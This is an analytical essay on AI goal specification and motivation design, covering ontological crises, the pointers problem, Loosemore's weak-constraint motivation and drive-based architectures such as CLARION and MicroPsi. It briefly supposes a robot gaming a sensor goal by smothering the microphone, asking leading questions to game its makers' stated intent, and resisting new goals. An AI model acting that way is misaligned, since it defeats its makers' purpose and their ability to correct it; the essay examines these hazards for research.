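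Another reply is to point at the concept indirectly. Instead of defining "child", the makers could write "protect whatever the programmers mean by 'child'" and leave the robot to work out the meaning. *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length proposal of 2001, contains a version of this. Programmers may see that some behaviour matters before the AI can see why. They then affirm the link between the behaviour and its purpose, which the AI treats as evidence. Once the AI has confirmed the link well enough not to need the programmers' word, the link becomes an ordinary belief.

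Having the system consider its designers' ideals helps with the interpretation problem, because it lets the designers admit that their wording is imperfect. *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, a forum question, compares the task to training a system to read a user's handwriting and to ask when something is ambiguous. A robot unsure whether the fifteen-year-old next door counts as a child could ring the parents.

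Defining the goal by what the programmers meant does not help on the robot's first day, because the robot would first need the concepts of a programmer and of meaning something by a word. Both are harder to learn than the concept of a child, and the first requires a concept of a person. The makers would also have to say what counts as evidence of their meaning. If the evidence is what the programmers say when asked, the robot could do well by asking leading questions. A robot could also find out what they meant without being motivated to act on it, just as a lawyer can understand what a contract was meant to achieve while working for the other party. Loosemore replied to such worries that an AI confused enough to misread its goals so badly would never become powerful. That may be true of a robot that cannot work out what people mean, but it does not cover one that works it out and has a goal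 that refers to something else.

The makers could avoid concepts by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings. The robot has a microphone from the start, so they could tell it to keep the amount of high-pitched crying below some level. This goal is explicit, and the robot can act on it immediately. The missing-concept problem therefore rules out only those first-day goals that contain concepts the robot lacks.

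The makers care about the child, but the robot's goal is now to keep the microphone quiet. It could do this by comforting her when she cries, but also by driving to the far end of the house or putting a cushion over the microphone or the child. A child who has swallowed bleach may also be completely quiet. Adding more sensor readings to the goal would close some of these gaps, but each would create new ones.

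In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a more sophisticated version, in which superintelligent machines would be hard-wired to recognise human expressions of happiness as their values. Yudkowsky criticised the idea in a book chapter, and explained in a 2006 email that other researchers had made similar mistakes but he had singled Hibbard out for putting his in print. Yudkowsky worried that such a machine might fill the world with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard objected that this imagines a machine that is brilliant in general but absurdly stupid in the one part that recognises people. The objection works if the recogniser improves along with the rest of the machine and the goal follows the improved version. If its makers fixed the recogniser in 2001, it would not improve, while the rest of the machine would get better at finding things that trigger it.

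The remaining option is to accept the argument and add the goal later, once the robot has learned what a child is. Builders of language models do roughly this. They first train the model on a huge amount of text, then train it further and give it tasks in words. This is the most convincing of the four replies because it needs no shortcut. The missing concept affects only when the goal can be added, so builders can still use explicit goals.

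This approach has drawbacks. Until the robot is given its goal, something else has to motivate it, and that motive may leave habits behind. For example, a robot that has spent a year satisfying its curiosity may have come to enjoy watching things fall off tables. If it already represents goals of its own, it may have a reason to resist new ones, by Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity. The makers also have to decide when its concept of a child is good enough, and find that concept among everything else it has learned. Suppose it learned from one girl in one house, and its concept is "person under 1.2 metres who lives here". It will pass every test involving her but ignore a friend who comes to play.

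### When the vocabulary changes

The robot keeps learning after it has the goal. It may revise its model of the house, or replace the model with one that divides the world quite differently. If the makers wrote the goal in terms of the old model, the goal may then have no definite meaning.

Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states or things in an agent's model of the world. The agent starts with a utility function over the states of its old model. When it acquires a better model with different states, it has to work out what its old preferences imply about the new states before it can plan.

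De Blanc's approach is to look for a translation between the models under which they behave as similarly as possible. He works with small models that have a finite number of states. The translation can be probabilistic, so that a new state may count as partly one old state and partly another. Write φ(*s* | *n*) for the degree to which the new state *n* counts as the old state *s*. The new utility is then

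U_new(*n*) = Σ φ(*s* | *n*) · U_old(*s*).

Suppose the robot's old model places the child in one of two rooms. The kitchen has a utility of 0 because of the stove, and the playroom has a utility of 10. If the robot waits, the child stays where she is. If it leads her away, she ends up in the playroom. The robot then learns that there is also a hall, through which she comes in from the garden. If it waits while she is in the hall, she goes into the kitchen three times out of ten and into the playroom otherwise. If it leads her from the hall, she ends up in the playroom.

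The kitchen and the playroom behave as they did before, so each translates to itself. To translate the hall, the robot compares two ways of making a prediction. It can predict with the new model and then translate the result, which gives a 0.3 chance of the kitchen and a 0.7 chance of the playroom. Or it can first translate "hall" into old states and then predict with the old model, in which she stays put. The two predictions match only if "hall" translates to 0.3 kitchen and 0.7 playroom.

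| New state | Counts as kitchen | Counts as playroom | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Playroom | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

If the robot had translated the hall as half kitchen and half playroom, its utility would have been 5, and the two predictions would have disagreed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of such disagreement, is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.08 for this translation and 0 for the one in the table. In less tidy examples, no translation fits perfectly, and a computer has to search for the best fit.

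The comparison has to run in both directions. A translation that turned every new state into "playroom" would pass the test so far, since a child in the playroom stays in the playroom on either route. But it fails when "kitchen" is translated from the old model into the new one and back, because the result is "playroom".

The method can't account for dangers that were missing from the old model. Suppose the hall contains a steep staircase. The old model had no stairs or falls, so the old utilities don't cover them, and the hall keeps its value of 7. The method also relies on how states behave under the robot's actions, which may not be what people cared about. If the new model revealed that one of the two "children" in the house had always been a walking doll, and the doll moved much as a child does, the translation would give the doll the child's value.

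De Blanc's procedure also returns the best available translation even when that translation is poor. A person who discovers that there are no ghosts may conclude that nobody needs to keep them happy, but the procedure would substitute whatever behaves most like a ghost. Searching for a good translation between models with a few states is also very different from searching for one for an AGI's world-model, whose states nobody could list.

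Another approach is to keep correcting the concept as it changes. *Novamente goal system*, a mailing-list post about an AGI design called Novamente, suggests that continual contact with friendly humans may be the only way to keep such a system's notion of friendliness acceptable to people as it evolves. The reason given is that people who talk to each other often tend to keep the same definitions of their concepts, though the post describes this as an incomplete solution. The robot would hear every day how the family uses the word "child" and adjust when it got the word wrong. The family could correct mistakes that it noticed, such as the neglected playmate, but would have more trouble with a shift in the robot's concept that affected only situations nobody had met yet.

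### Whose concept of a child?

De Blanc's agent translates between two models of its own. The robot's makers also have to translate a goal from their world-model into the robot's, and they cannot print out either model.

John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their world-models. A latent variable is part of a model's explanation for observations but isn't observed directly. The parents see their daughter's face, hear her cough and read a thermometer, and "healthy" is part of their explanation for all of it. The pointers problem is to find out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the ones people care about, if any do.

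Wentworth's point raises a problem for the suggestion that the robot should protect whatever its programmers mean. What they mean is a variable in their own model, and that model contains mistakes. If the parents believe that the girl is allergic to strawberries and the robot learns that she isn't, the goal "keep her allergy under control" refers to nothing, and a sensible robot would return to the goal of keeping her healthy. But it can't solve the problem by aiming at what the parents believe, because they want her to be healthy and would be horrified by a robot that only made sure they kept believing she was.

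The pointers problem and the missing-concept problem therefore arise at different stages. A robot may have an excellent concept of a healthy child and still have a goal that refers to her parents' peace of mind, if that was the concept in its model that best matched the examples they gave it.

### Can two sets of concepts be untranslatable?

How serious this problem is depends on how far the robot's concepts could differ from ours. Loosemore discussed this on LessWrong with a critic of his paper about the "maverick nanny". The critic worried that an AGI might have a concept that almost always matches our distinction between giving people choices and forcing them, but differs from it in a few terrible cases. Even if the system contained a suitable concept, people would have to find it before they could use it in a goal.

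Loosemore compared this to meeting a people whose word for "cook" seems to match ours but turns out to also cover carving one's initials on a tree. He thought that, on some theories of meaning, concepts could not be this alien. If a concept is a large cluster of weak constraints linking it to other concepts, two systems can always combine their concepts into new ones that bridge the gap. No single constraint matters much, so there would be no hidden case in which the translation went disastrously wrong. He expected such systems to converge on the same meanings. "Psychological manipulation" would end up close to "force" without anyone listing it as a special case, because both are connected with deception and harm.

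He acknowledged that although such a system might be far more reliable than one built on logic, nobody could prove it. The evidence would have to come from how well these systems work in practice, and he thought they worked better than one would expect.

The critic identified the weak point in Loosemore's argument. A concept made of many weak constraints is safe if the constraints fail independently, and the critic saw little reason to believe that they do. Loosemore agreed that this was their point of disagreement, and maintained that the constraints are extremely independent. The robot raised in one house is a problem for his claim, because all its constraints on "child" come from the same girl, rooms and cameras, so a visiting child could violate many of them at once. The critic suggested taking a system through a series of changes in its surroundings to see whether its concepts hold up.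 This would test Loosemore's claim directly, although a system that passed might still fail after the next change.

Research on trained neural networks gives him some support. A text-embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and two such models normally produce lists with no obvious similarity. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a translator between such models without showing it any matched pairs, and its translations came close to the second model's own lists. This should have failed if the models had very different concepts. But all of these models learned from human writing, which may account for much of the agreement. A translation that is close on average can also be wrong in a few important cases.

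Finding one particular concept has proved harder. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to split a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that the features found depend heavily on the random numbers used to start training. For one large autoencoder on the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features reappeared when they changed those numbers. A feature labelled "child" might therefore be partly a product of the autoencoder.

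Simpler methods often do better when there are labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect something from a model's internal activity, such as whether a text mentions a child. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes across 113 tasks, including some with few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes occasionally did better but had no consistent advantage.

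These results make it more plausible that a goal could be added after the concept has formed, since people can often find a usable version of a concept inside a network that has learned it. But they need examples to find it, and the robot's makers would have to supply them. If every example shows a child awake and on her feet, a probe may do very well in testing and still miss a child asleep under a blanket on the sofa.

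## Motivation as many weak constraints

If builders add the goal after the robot has learned what a child is, they still have to find one concept inside the robot and make everything depend on it. Richard Loosemore proposed a design in which nobody writes such a goal. A large number of weak preferences would each influence the robot's thinking a little, and no single preference would decide what it tries to do.

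### From 2005 to 2014

In August 2005, Loosemore wrote that an AGI would need an intelligence and "a motivational system underneath" it to determine what the intelligence feels compelled to do. By October he called this the motivational/emotional system, and in the 2008 exchange with Waser he shortened it to MES. He thought people were built the same way. Wilson quotes him describing humans as intellectual systems with aggressive motivational systems "tacked on underneath", and replies that nobody knows how cleanly the human brain divides into such parts.

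Loosemore argued from research on complex systems that one cannot predict how a large number of interacting elements will behave without trying them, so he did not claim to know in advance which motivational system would work. He wanted software that would let someone with no great programming skill build a hundred designs with different local mechanisms, feed them all the same data and compare the results within a week. Wilson answered that a hundred designs a week would have to be either very simple or very similar. He also cited Eurisko, a program for which Doug Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb, as an earlier example of such trial and error. Loosemore complained that nobody had varied the local mechanisms of a complete AGI, and Wilson replied that no one had a complete AGI to test.

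Loosemore explains the mechanism more clearly in a later mailing-list post, *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011). He describes thinking as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each of which keeps adjusting its state to fit its neighbours better. He calls this process weak constraint relaxation. He compares the swarm to a soup in which atoms form molecules. The molecules stand for the contents of working memory, such as the thought that there is a cup on the table. They change all the time, but the agents always move "downhill" towards more stable arrangements.

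Something outside the agents has to hold some of them in place, or they could settle into arrangements that have nothing to do with the world. The senses hold some of them. For example, an agent connected to the retina takes its state from the light that falls there, whatever its neighbours are doing. Other agents then arrange themselves around this agent, which Loosemore calls a seed, and this influences what the system thinks is there. The motivation system is a second source of seeds, "a diffuse collection of agents" that push the thinking system to want certain things and so influence what it considers doing.

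He said that the human motivation system consists of several modules, some empathic and others selfish or aggressive, and that the builders of an AGI could leave out the selfish and aggressive ones. He also claimed that the result would be extremely stable and therefore safe.

### Two kinds of design

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore named this kind of system Swarm Relaxation Intelligence and contrasted it with Canonical Logical AI, the design he thought most people had in mind when they warned about AGI.

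| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Represent things in the world | May represent things, but may equally have no clear meaning on their own |
| Inside an element | No active machinery that could make combinations unpredictable | Probably active machinery, so that groups behave like a swarm |
| How thinking proceeds | Logical machinery joins elements into statements, each with a degree of truth, and derives further statements | Elements change state together to satisfy many weak constraints |
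| Motivation | Goal statements, machinery for finding subgoals, and an expected utility to maximise | The same kind of relaxation as in thinking, with much less reliance on explicit goals |
| Calculated truth values and utilities | Central | Absent, or of little influence |

These descriptions apply to the core of a system. A Canonical Logical AI may use a neural network to process camera images, as long as the part that reasons and chooses works with statements.

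Designs can fall between the table's columns. NARS, for example, has no overall utility function, but it fits the left-hand column better because a programmer can read each of its statements, whereas in a swarm the meaning may lie only in the pattern that many elements form together.

The MES was described in 2005 as separate from the intellect, while the motivation described in 2014 uses the same mechanism as thinking. These descriptions are compatible because the motivational elements can be a distinct group with their own function and still influence the rest of the system through ordinary constraints.

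### Relaxation with numbers

A standard formula for neural networks, which the physicist John Hopfield made well known in 1982, shows what moving "downhill" can mean. It is an illustration and not Loosemore's own formula. Give each element *i* a state *s(i)*, which is 1 if the element is on and 0 if it is off. The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ *w(i,j)s(i)s(j)* − Σ *b(i)s(i)*.

The weight *w(i,j)* links elements *i* and *j*. A positive weight lowers the energy when both are on, and a negative weight raises it. The bias *b(i)* lowers or raises the energy when element *i* is on, regardless of the others. The first sum is halved because it counts every pair twice.

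To relax, the network checks one element at a time. It adds up the weights of that element's links to elements that are on, and then adds the element's bias. If this total is above 0, the element switches on or stays on. If it is below 0, the element switches off or stays off. Each switch lowers E by the size of the total. The energy cannot fall for ever, so the network eventually reaches a state in which no element has a reason to switch. (This holds if each link has the same weight in both directions.)

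After its first year, the household robot is vacuuming the kitchen when the child walks up to the stove. Five elements are enough to roughly model what happens next. The camera fixes two of them, "child near stove" and "mother beside her". The other three are free: the thought "she could get burnt" and two candidate plans, "go to her" and "keep vacuuming". The numbers are invented.

| Link | Weight |
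|---|---|
| child near stove – she could get burnt | +3 |
| mother beside her – she could get burnt | −8 |
| she could get burnt – go to her | +4 |
| go to her – keep vacuuming | −3 |

The motivation system supplies three biases. A calm temperament gives "she could get burnt" a bias of −1, so that the robot does not worry without a reason. A liking for company gives "go to her" +1, and a liking for clean floors gives "keep vacuuming" +2. The mother is out of the room.

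| Element checked | Total | Result | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start: only "keep vacuuming" and "child near stove" are on) | | | −2 |
| she could get burnt | 3 − 1 = 2 | switches on | −4 |
| go to her | 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | switches on | −6 |
| keep vacuuming | −3 + 2 = −1 | switches off | −7 |

If the network checks the elements again, none switches, so the robot leaves the vacuum cleaner and goes to the child. The order of checking makes no difference here, because "go to her" cannot switch on until the thought of a burn does, and "keep vacuuming" cannot switch off until "go to her" is on.

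If the mother had been standing there from the start, the total for "she could get burnt" would have been 3 − 8 − 1 = −6. The thought would not have formed, and the robot would have gone on vacuuming. One more link was enough to do this, without anyone writing an exception for mothers into a rule about stoves. Loosemore regards this as the design's main attraction, because it lets as much context as possible act on a plan while it is still forming.

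The network does worse if the mother arrives after the robot has reached the child. The total for "she could get burnt" is then 3 − 8 + 4 − 1 = −2, so that thought turns off. But "go to her" stays on because of its bias of +1, which holds "keep vacuuming" off at −3 + 2 = −1. The energy is now −1. Going back to vacuuming would lower it to −2, but the robot would have to switch off one plan and switch on the other at the same time, and the network changes only one element at a time. The robot therefore stays beside the child even though her mother is already looking after her.

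This is a local minimum, a state that no single switch can improve although a better state exists. Programmers often add some randomness so that elements occasionally switch against their totals and the network can escape, but this does not solve the problem in general. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, which treats the coherence of beliefs and choices as a problem of this kind, contains a proof that finding the best state is NP-hard. No known method does so quickly in every large network. Relaxation finds a state that fits together reasonably well, but a designer who needs the best one needs another method.

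With only five elements, the network also looks more fragile than Loosemore intends. The link of −8 is not really a weak constraint, because it can outweigh everything else. He has in mind a system with so many links that no single one could outweigh the rest.

### A plan without a goal statement

The plan formed because it fitted what the robot saw, what it expected to happen and what it was inclined to do. No element in the network stands for "child safe", and the robot never compares the kitchen with a description of how the kitchen should be.

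A real plan would need far more than one element. In the online discussion of his 2014 paper, Loosemore compared planning to a recognition network running backwards. A network that recognises images starts with many small details and ends with a few abstract descriptions. In planning, a few abstract elements first activate more detailed ones, which activate still more detailed ones. "Go to her" might activate "put the vacuum cleaner down" and "left of the table", and these would activate particular wheel movements. If the cat is asleep to the left of the table, the elements for that route lose support and the robot goes round the other way.

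The link of +4 between "she could get burnt" and "go to her" resembles a goal, since it contains most of the robot's concern for the child, but it does less than a goal would because it supports only one response. To arrive at the idea of the rolling ball, as a planner could, the network would need further links between the ball, the child's movements and the thought of a burn, and it would have to learn these from experience. This may happen easily in a large network with rich links, but a network of five elements is no evidence that it would.

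Explicit goals can still appear, because Loosemore kept a goal stack alongside the motivational system. Suppose the kitchen door is shut when the robot sees the child through the glass. The network settles on "go to her", and the robot writes "robot beside child" on a stack. Means-ends analysis then adds "door open" above it, as it did for the cup. The owner could read both items, but the bottom one is a temporary product of the relaxation and should disappear when the pattern that produced it changes. If the robot sees the mother pick the child up, "go to her" loses support and the robot can clear the stack, provided the builders have made the stack depend on the network.

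### The first day again

The robot has none of the concepts in the example on its first day. Unlike a goal stack with "child safe" at the bottom, a network of weak constraints can at least start operating without them, because the motivation system can bias whatever elements already exist.

Besides the curiosity that Loosemore recommended, the makers might build in a mild pull towards moving things and towards sounds in the range of the human voice, and a preference for moving slowly near anything warm. When the child crosses the room, the camera switches on an element for a moving patch and the microphone switches on one for a voice-like sound. Each is linked to "turn towards it" with a weight of +1, and a small penalty for effort gives that plan a bias of −1. The total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the robot turns its head. If only one element were on, the total would be 0 and the robot would not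 turn.

A simple learning rule can begin to build a concept from this. Suppose the link between two elements grows by 0.1 each time they are on together, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. Suppose also that the element for the patch has a bias of −1, so it normally stays off when the camera detects nothing. After eleven encounters, the link between sound and patch has reached 1.1. The next time the robot hears the voice from another room, the total for the patch is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the element switches on and the robot expects to see something it can only hear. As warmth, footsteps and the rattle of a particular toy join the cluster, it comes closer to what could be called a concept of a person.

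The early pulls towards motion and voices act on the new cluster from the beginning, because motion and voices are among its features. The makers do not have to wait until the concept is finished, then find it and attach a goal to it. Loosemore similarly described in the online discussion how developers would raise the system from a baby state to adulthood, keep its motivation in step with its concepts throughout, and watch for deviations.

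A robot with these early biases could become devoted to a television, which moves, talks and is warm at the back. Even if the robot becomes attached to the child, wanting to be near her is different from wanting to protect her. On the first day the biases, like the goal of keeping the crying down, can refer only to features the sensors detect. There are many biases and each is weaker than that goal, so the robot is less likely to put a cushion over the microphone, but they do not yet refer to the child's safety. Once the robot can think of a burn, something has to connect that thought to its motivation system. The whole proposal depends on this connection, but Loosemore's accounts of 2011 and 2014 give no rule for making it.

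### Could such a system improve itself?

In the 2008 exchange, Waser also objected that the MES, as Loosemore had specified it, had no mechanism for making the whole system more efficient. He granted that this made it safer, since such a mechanism could be a single point of failure. But he expected evolution or the system's owners to favour adding one, and he did not see how an MES without one could become a "seed AGI", a system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than at the start.

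Loosemore's message already contained a partial answer. In an MES, self-improvement can be a tendency like any other. People generally try to get better at things without obsessing over it, and an AGI could do the same if its builders included the tendency. He agreed that they would more or less have to include it for the system to work well. This answers the charge that an MES could not improve at all, but it does not explain how a collection of local constraints would detect that, say, its memory is badly organised and needs rebuilding. A learning rule like Hebb's improves individual links but does not change the overall design.

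Waser thought the system would have to work out its own utility function before it could optimise anything. He argued that every MES has one, equal to the weighted sum of all its urges and constraints, and that a goal-stack system with several weighted stacks could imitate any MES. He is formally right about the kitchen example, because −E is such a sum. But −E ranks states of the robot's network, not states of the kitchen, so it can rise from 2 to 7 while the child is still standing at the stove. The network also does not reliably find the highest value, as the scene where the mother arrives late shows. A system that worked out this function and set about maximising it would therefore be a new design, and it might behave differently from the original.

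### Precedents and missing parts

Relaxation itself is well established. Loosemore's standard example is the interactive activation model of word recognition, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has elements for strokes, letters and words, which support or inhibit one another. If the last letter of "WOR_" is smudged and could be an R or a K, the element for "WORK" gains support from the first three letters and in turn supports the K. The model does this without a step-by-step procedure for trying out possible words.

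Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram's program DECO does something similar for decisions. *Inference Plan* describes how it handles the case of Howard, a decision theorist who has an offer from another university. The network has two elements for actions, move and stay, and nine for goals, such as prestige, salary, excitement and comfort for his family. Actions and goals that help each other have positive links. Moving and staying strongly inhibit each other, and excitement and comfort for himself inhibit each other half as strongly. An element that is always on activates three goals that Howard values for their own sake, which are advancing science, his family's happiness and his own. The network settles on the move in fewer than a hundred cycles. If Howard also values his own comfort and his family's for their own sake, it settles on staying.

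DECO is a working program that uses relaxation to choose actions and revise goals at the same time. Howard's own comfort, for example, ends up with much less weight than his other goals because it conflicts with the excitement of the new job. But each element in DECO stands for one explicit goal or action that a programmer typed in. The program therefore supports the idea that weak constraints can choose between known options, but it gives no evidence that they could motivate a machine that has no concepts for its options yet.

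Some brain researchers also give relaxation a part in planning. In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2019) propose a model in which areas of the cortex quickly suggest a plan through parallel constraint satisfaction, and other areas then predict its outcome. A robot built this way could settle on "carry the child out of the kitchen", predict that she would scream, and look for another plan.

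Running an entire general intelligence this way, including its diffuse motivation, remains untested. Loosemore joked in his 2014 paper that there were no working general systems of the logical type and about seven billion of the swarm type, meaning people. That count assumes his own theory of how people think, and it doesn't explain how to build such a system. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he acknowledges that swarm relaxation AGI systems "have not been built yet", although parts such as neural networks exist.

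Large language models have since given him some support. They are far more general than any logic-based program, and most of their elements have no clear meaning on their own. But they do not relax in his sense, because a standard model passes its input once through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text it produces, rather than letting its elements adjust to one another until they settle. Their success favours networks over logic, but it is little evidence on whether a separate system of diffuse motivational constraints would work.

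Loosemore said in the online discussion that he had kept most of his design unpublished because the mechanisms that make the motivation safe also make the rest of the system very powerful, and he could hardly explain one without giving away the other. Other researchers therefore have a general description and some older models to work from, but no implementation in which they could check how a robot's early attraction to motion and voices would turn into concern for a child.

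## Drives and needs that produce goals

Unlike Loosemore's design, those in which drives produce explicit goals have existed as working programs since the 1990s. In these programs, a separate mechanism turns drives, such as those for energy and company, into a goal for a planner. The household robot might still have "robot at dock" on its goal stack, but only because its battery is low.

### From a drive to a goal in CLARION

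CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed as a model of the human mind, has two levels of motivation. The lower level consists of drives, which are implicit, meaning that the system has no ready access to the process that produces them. The upper level consists of explicit goals. Wilson and colleagues consider the drives more essential. They adopt the psychologist Clark Hull's idea of a drive as a "pre-conceptual representation of motives", and think that explicit goals arise to clarify and supplement drives.

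Some of CLARION's built-in drives are bodily, such as those for food, sleep and avoiding danger. Others are mostly social, such as those for affiliation, fairness and nurturance, and there is also one for curiosity. The system can acquire further drives through conditioning or instruction. It computes the strength of a drive with the formula

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline.

The deficit is the size of the need or, for a social drive, a lasting sensitivity to it. The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to that need. The gain and baseline are settings that vary between drives and between individuals. Because the formula multiplies stimulus by deficit, the system takes opportunities as they arise. If it is slightly more hungry than thirsty but standing beside a tap with no food in sight, it will probably drink first.

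Multiplying also creates a problem, since a starving agent that sees no food would have a food drive no stronger than the baseline. For food, Wilson and colleagues use a variant that avoids this:

strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit).

A large deficit now produces some hunger even when the stimulus is zero.

A separate part of CLARION, the metacognitive subsystem, chooses the goal. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, give the strength of a goal *g* as

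gs(*g*) = Σ relevance(*d*, *g*) · ds(*d*),

where ds(*d*) is the strength of drive *d* and the relevance is how far that drive supports choosing the goal in the present situation. The subsystem then picks a goal at random, with better odds for the stronger ones:

P(*g*) = e^(gs(*g*)/τ) / Σ e^(gs(*h*)/τ).

The sum runs over all candidate goals *h*. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always chooses the strongest goal.

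The chosen goal then guides the subsystem that controls action. This subsystem has explicit rules of the form "in this state, with this goal, do that", and a neural network that has learned by trial and error which actions work. The rules and the network each propose an action, and the system carries out one of them.

### Recharge or play?

Suppose the robot is a year old and has two drives, one for energy and one for company. The energy drive uses the formula for food, and the company drive uses the one that Wilson and colleagues give for affiliation, 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20. The child is in the room and wants to play, so the stimulus for company is 0.8. The deficit is 0.5, which makes the drive's strength 0.50 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.20 = 0.40. The robot can choose between the goals "recharge" and "play". Each goal serves one drive fully and the other not at all, and the temperature is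 0.1. (Apart from the coefficients, the numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Energy drive | Company drive | Chance of choosing "recharge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 40%, dock out of sight | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.17 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Battery at 40%, dock in view | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Battery at 5%, dock out of sight | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.27 | 0.40 | 22% |

In the first two rows, the robot behaves sensibly. It plays while it has enough charge, but is likely to top up if it happens to pass the dock. The third row shows a fault, since the robot may well play until its battery runs out. Doubling the factor of 0.30 would raise the chance of recharging to about 80 per cent, but somebody has to notice the problem and change the setting. The owner could have found a missing goal by reading a list, but she would find this fault only by working through the numbers or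 discovering the robot with a dead battery.

A third goal might serve both drives. "Play beside the dock" could have a relevance of 0.6 to energy, since the robot would charge with interruptions, and 0.7 to company. With the dock in view, its strength is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.59, the highest of the three. Wilson and colleagues prefer this method, in which every drive contributes to a goal's strength, to a simpler one in which the strongest drive alone determines the goal. Under the simpler method, the robot would leave the child and recharge.

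As the battery fills, the energy drive weakens, and the robot could switch back and forth between the two goals. CLARION therefore gives the current goal a bonus. If the robot is at the dock and the company drive stays at 0.40, "play" overtakes "recharge" when the battery reaches 53 per cent. A bonus of 0.1 delays this until 65 per cent.

Most tests of CLARION compare it with people. Gomez and Sun simulated an experiment in which 141 people watched a video and later took a memory test. Those who had to ignore words on the screen scored slightly lower (32.88 against 34.68 on one version of the test). In the simulation, exercising self-control partly satisfied the drive for achievement. This reduced the drive's deficit, so the simulated participants relied more on automatic processes afterwards. Gomez and Sun aimed to reproduce only the direction of the difference, and the human difference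 was not statistically significant. The simulation therefore shows how drives could regulate effort, but it is weak evidence that they work this way in people.

### Needs, moods and feelings

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner described a similar arrangement in his Psi theory, and Joscha Bach turned it into a cognitive architecture called MicroPsi. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach gives each need, which he calls a demand, a target value. An urge signals how far the demand is from its target. Each demand also has a weight, a gain from satisfying events, a loss from frustrating ones, and a rate at which it drifts from the target by itself. Because of this drift, the agent has to keep satisfying its demands.

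Bach uses these settings to model personality. Suppose a kind word raises the level in the robot's tank for company by 0.1 and a scolding lowers it by 0.4. If the robot also gains little from being proved right, it will tend to avoid arguments, which is how Bach models an agreeable person. He had tried the model only in simple simulations with several agents.

MicroPsi gives learning a larger part in producing goals. The system generates a pleasure signal when a demand moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away. These signals link the urge to the situation the agent was in. A situation that satisfied the urge becomes a goal, and one that frustrated it becomes something to avoid. CLARION can also learn how relevant a goal is to a drive, but in MicroPsi a place or event that no designer thought of can itself become the goal.

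Psi theory also has modulators, which change how the system thinks without changing what it needs. Arousal makes it more ready to act, the resolution level sets how much detail it considers, and the selection threshold sets how hard it is for a new motive to replace the current one. If the robot's battery is at 3 per cent, it should take the first acceptable route to the dock. At 60 per cent, it has time to compare several.

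*A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* (Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, 2014) criticises MicroPsi because its bodily, cognitive and social needs are all hard-wired. Hard-wiring is partly an advantage for the robot's makers, since a need that has to work on the first day cannot depend on learning. But a hard-wired social need requires hard-wired ways of recognising social events. Bach's agents satisfy their need for affiliation through "legitimacy signals", such as signs of acceptance or affection. To detect such signals, a real robot would have to tell a smile from a frown.

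LIDA, a cognitive architecture from Stan Franklin's research group, uses feelings as its source of motivation. McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents*, include emotions among these feelings and build them into the cycle of perceiving, attending and acting that LIDA repeats. Their main addition is a range of responses that run from fast to slow, starting with alarms, then appraisals of what is happening, then attraction and aversion, and finally deliberation and planning. A robot with these capacities could pull its hand away from a hot pan before working out what had happened, dislike the pan the next time it saw it, and later plan a way of cooking that avoids touching it.

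### A ten-stage proposal

A recent design develops this line of work for agents whose actions mostly consist of conversation. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, replace food and water with needs such as competence, affiliation, legitimacy and reducing uncertainty. They divide each round of processing into ten stages:

1. Perceive the state of the conversation.
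2. Estimate the needs and the urges that result from them.
3. Set the modulators.
4. Summarise the resulting state as a feeling, such as concern.
5. Appraise the situation.
6. List possible actions.
7. Score the actions and select one.
8. Carry it out.
9. Evaluate the outcome and learn from it.
10. Blend the old motivational state with the new one, so that it does not change too abruptly.

The system sets its modulators in stage 3, before it appraises the situation in stage 5. If a user asks "Are you sure?", an agent with a strong need for competence might treat the question as a challenge, while the same agent in a calmer state might treat it as a request for sources. Separating the stages would let a programmer see whether an odd reply came from the agent's state or from its reading of the question.

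In stage 7, the scoring rule ensures that a serious weakness lowers an action's score sharply, even if the action is strong in another respect. Suppose an agent considers giving a distressed student a long explanation, which scores 0.9 for information and 0.1 for comfort. The rule takes the geometric mean of these scores, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, which is lower than their ordinary average of 0.5. It then multiplies the result by one minus the strength of each objection. An objection of 0.8, perhaps because the student has asked for quiet, reduces the score to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

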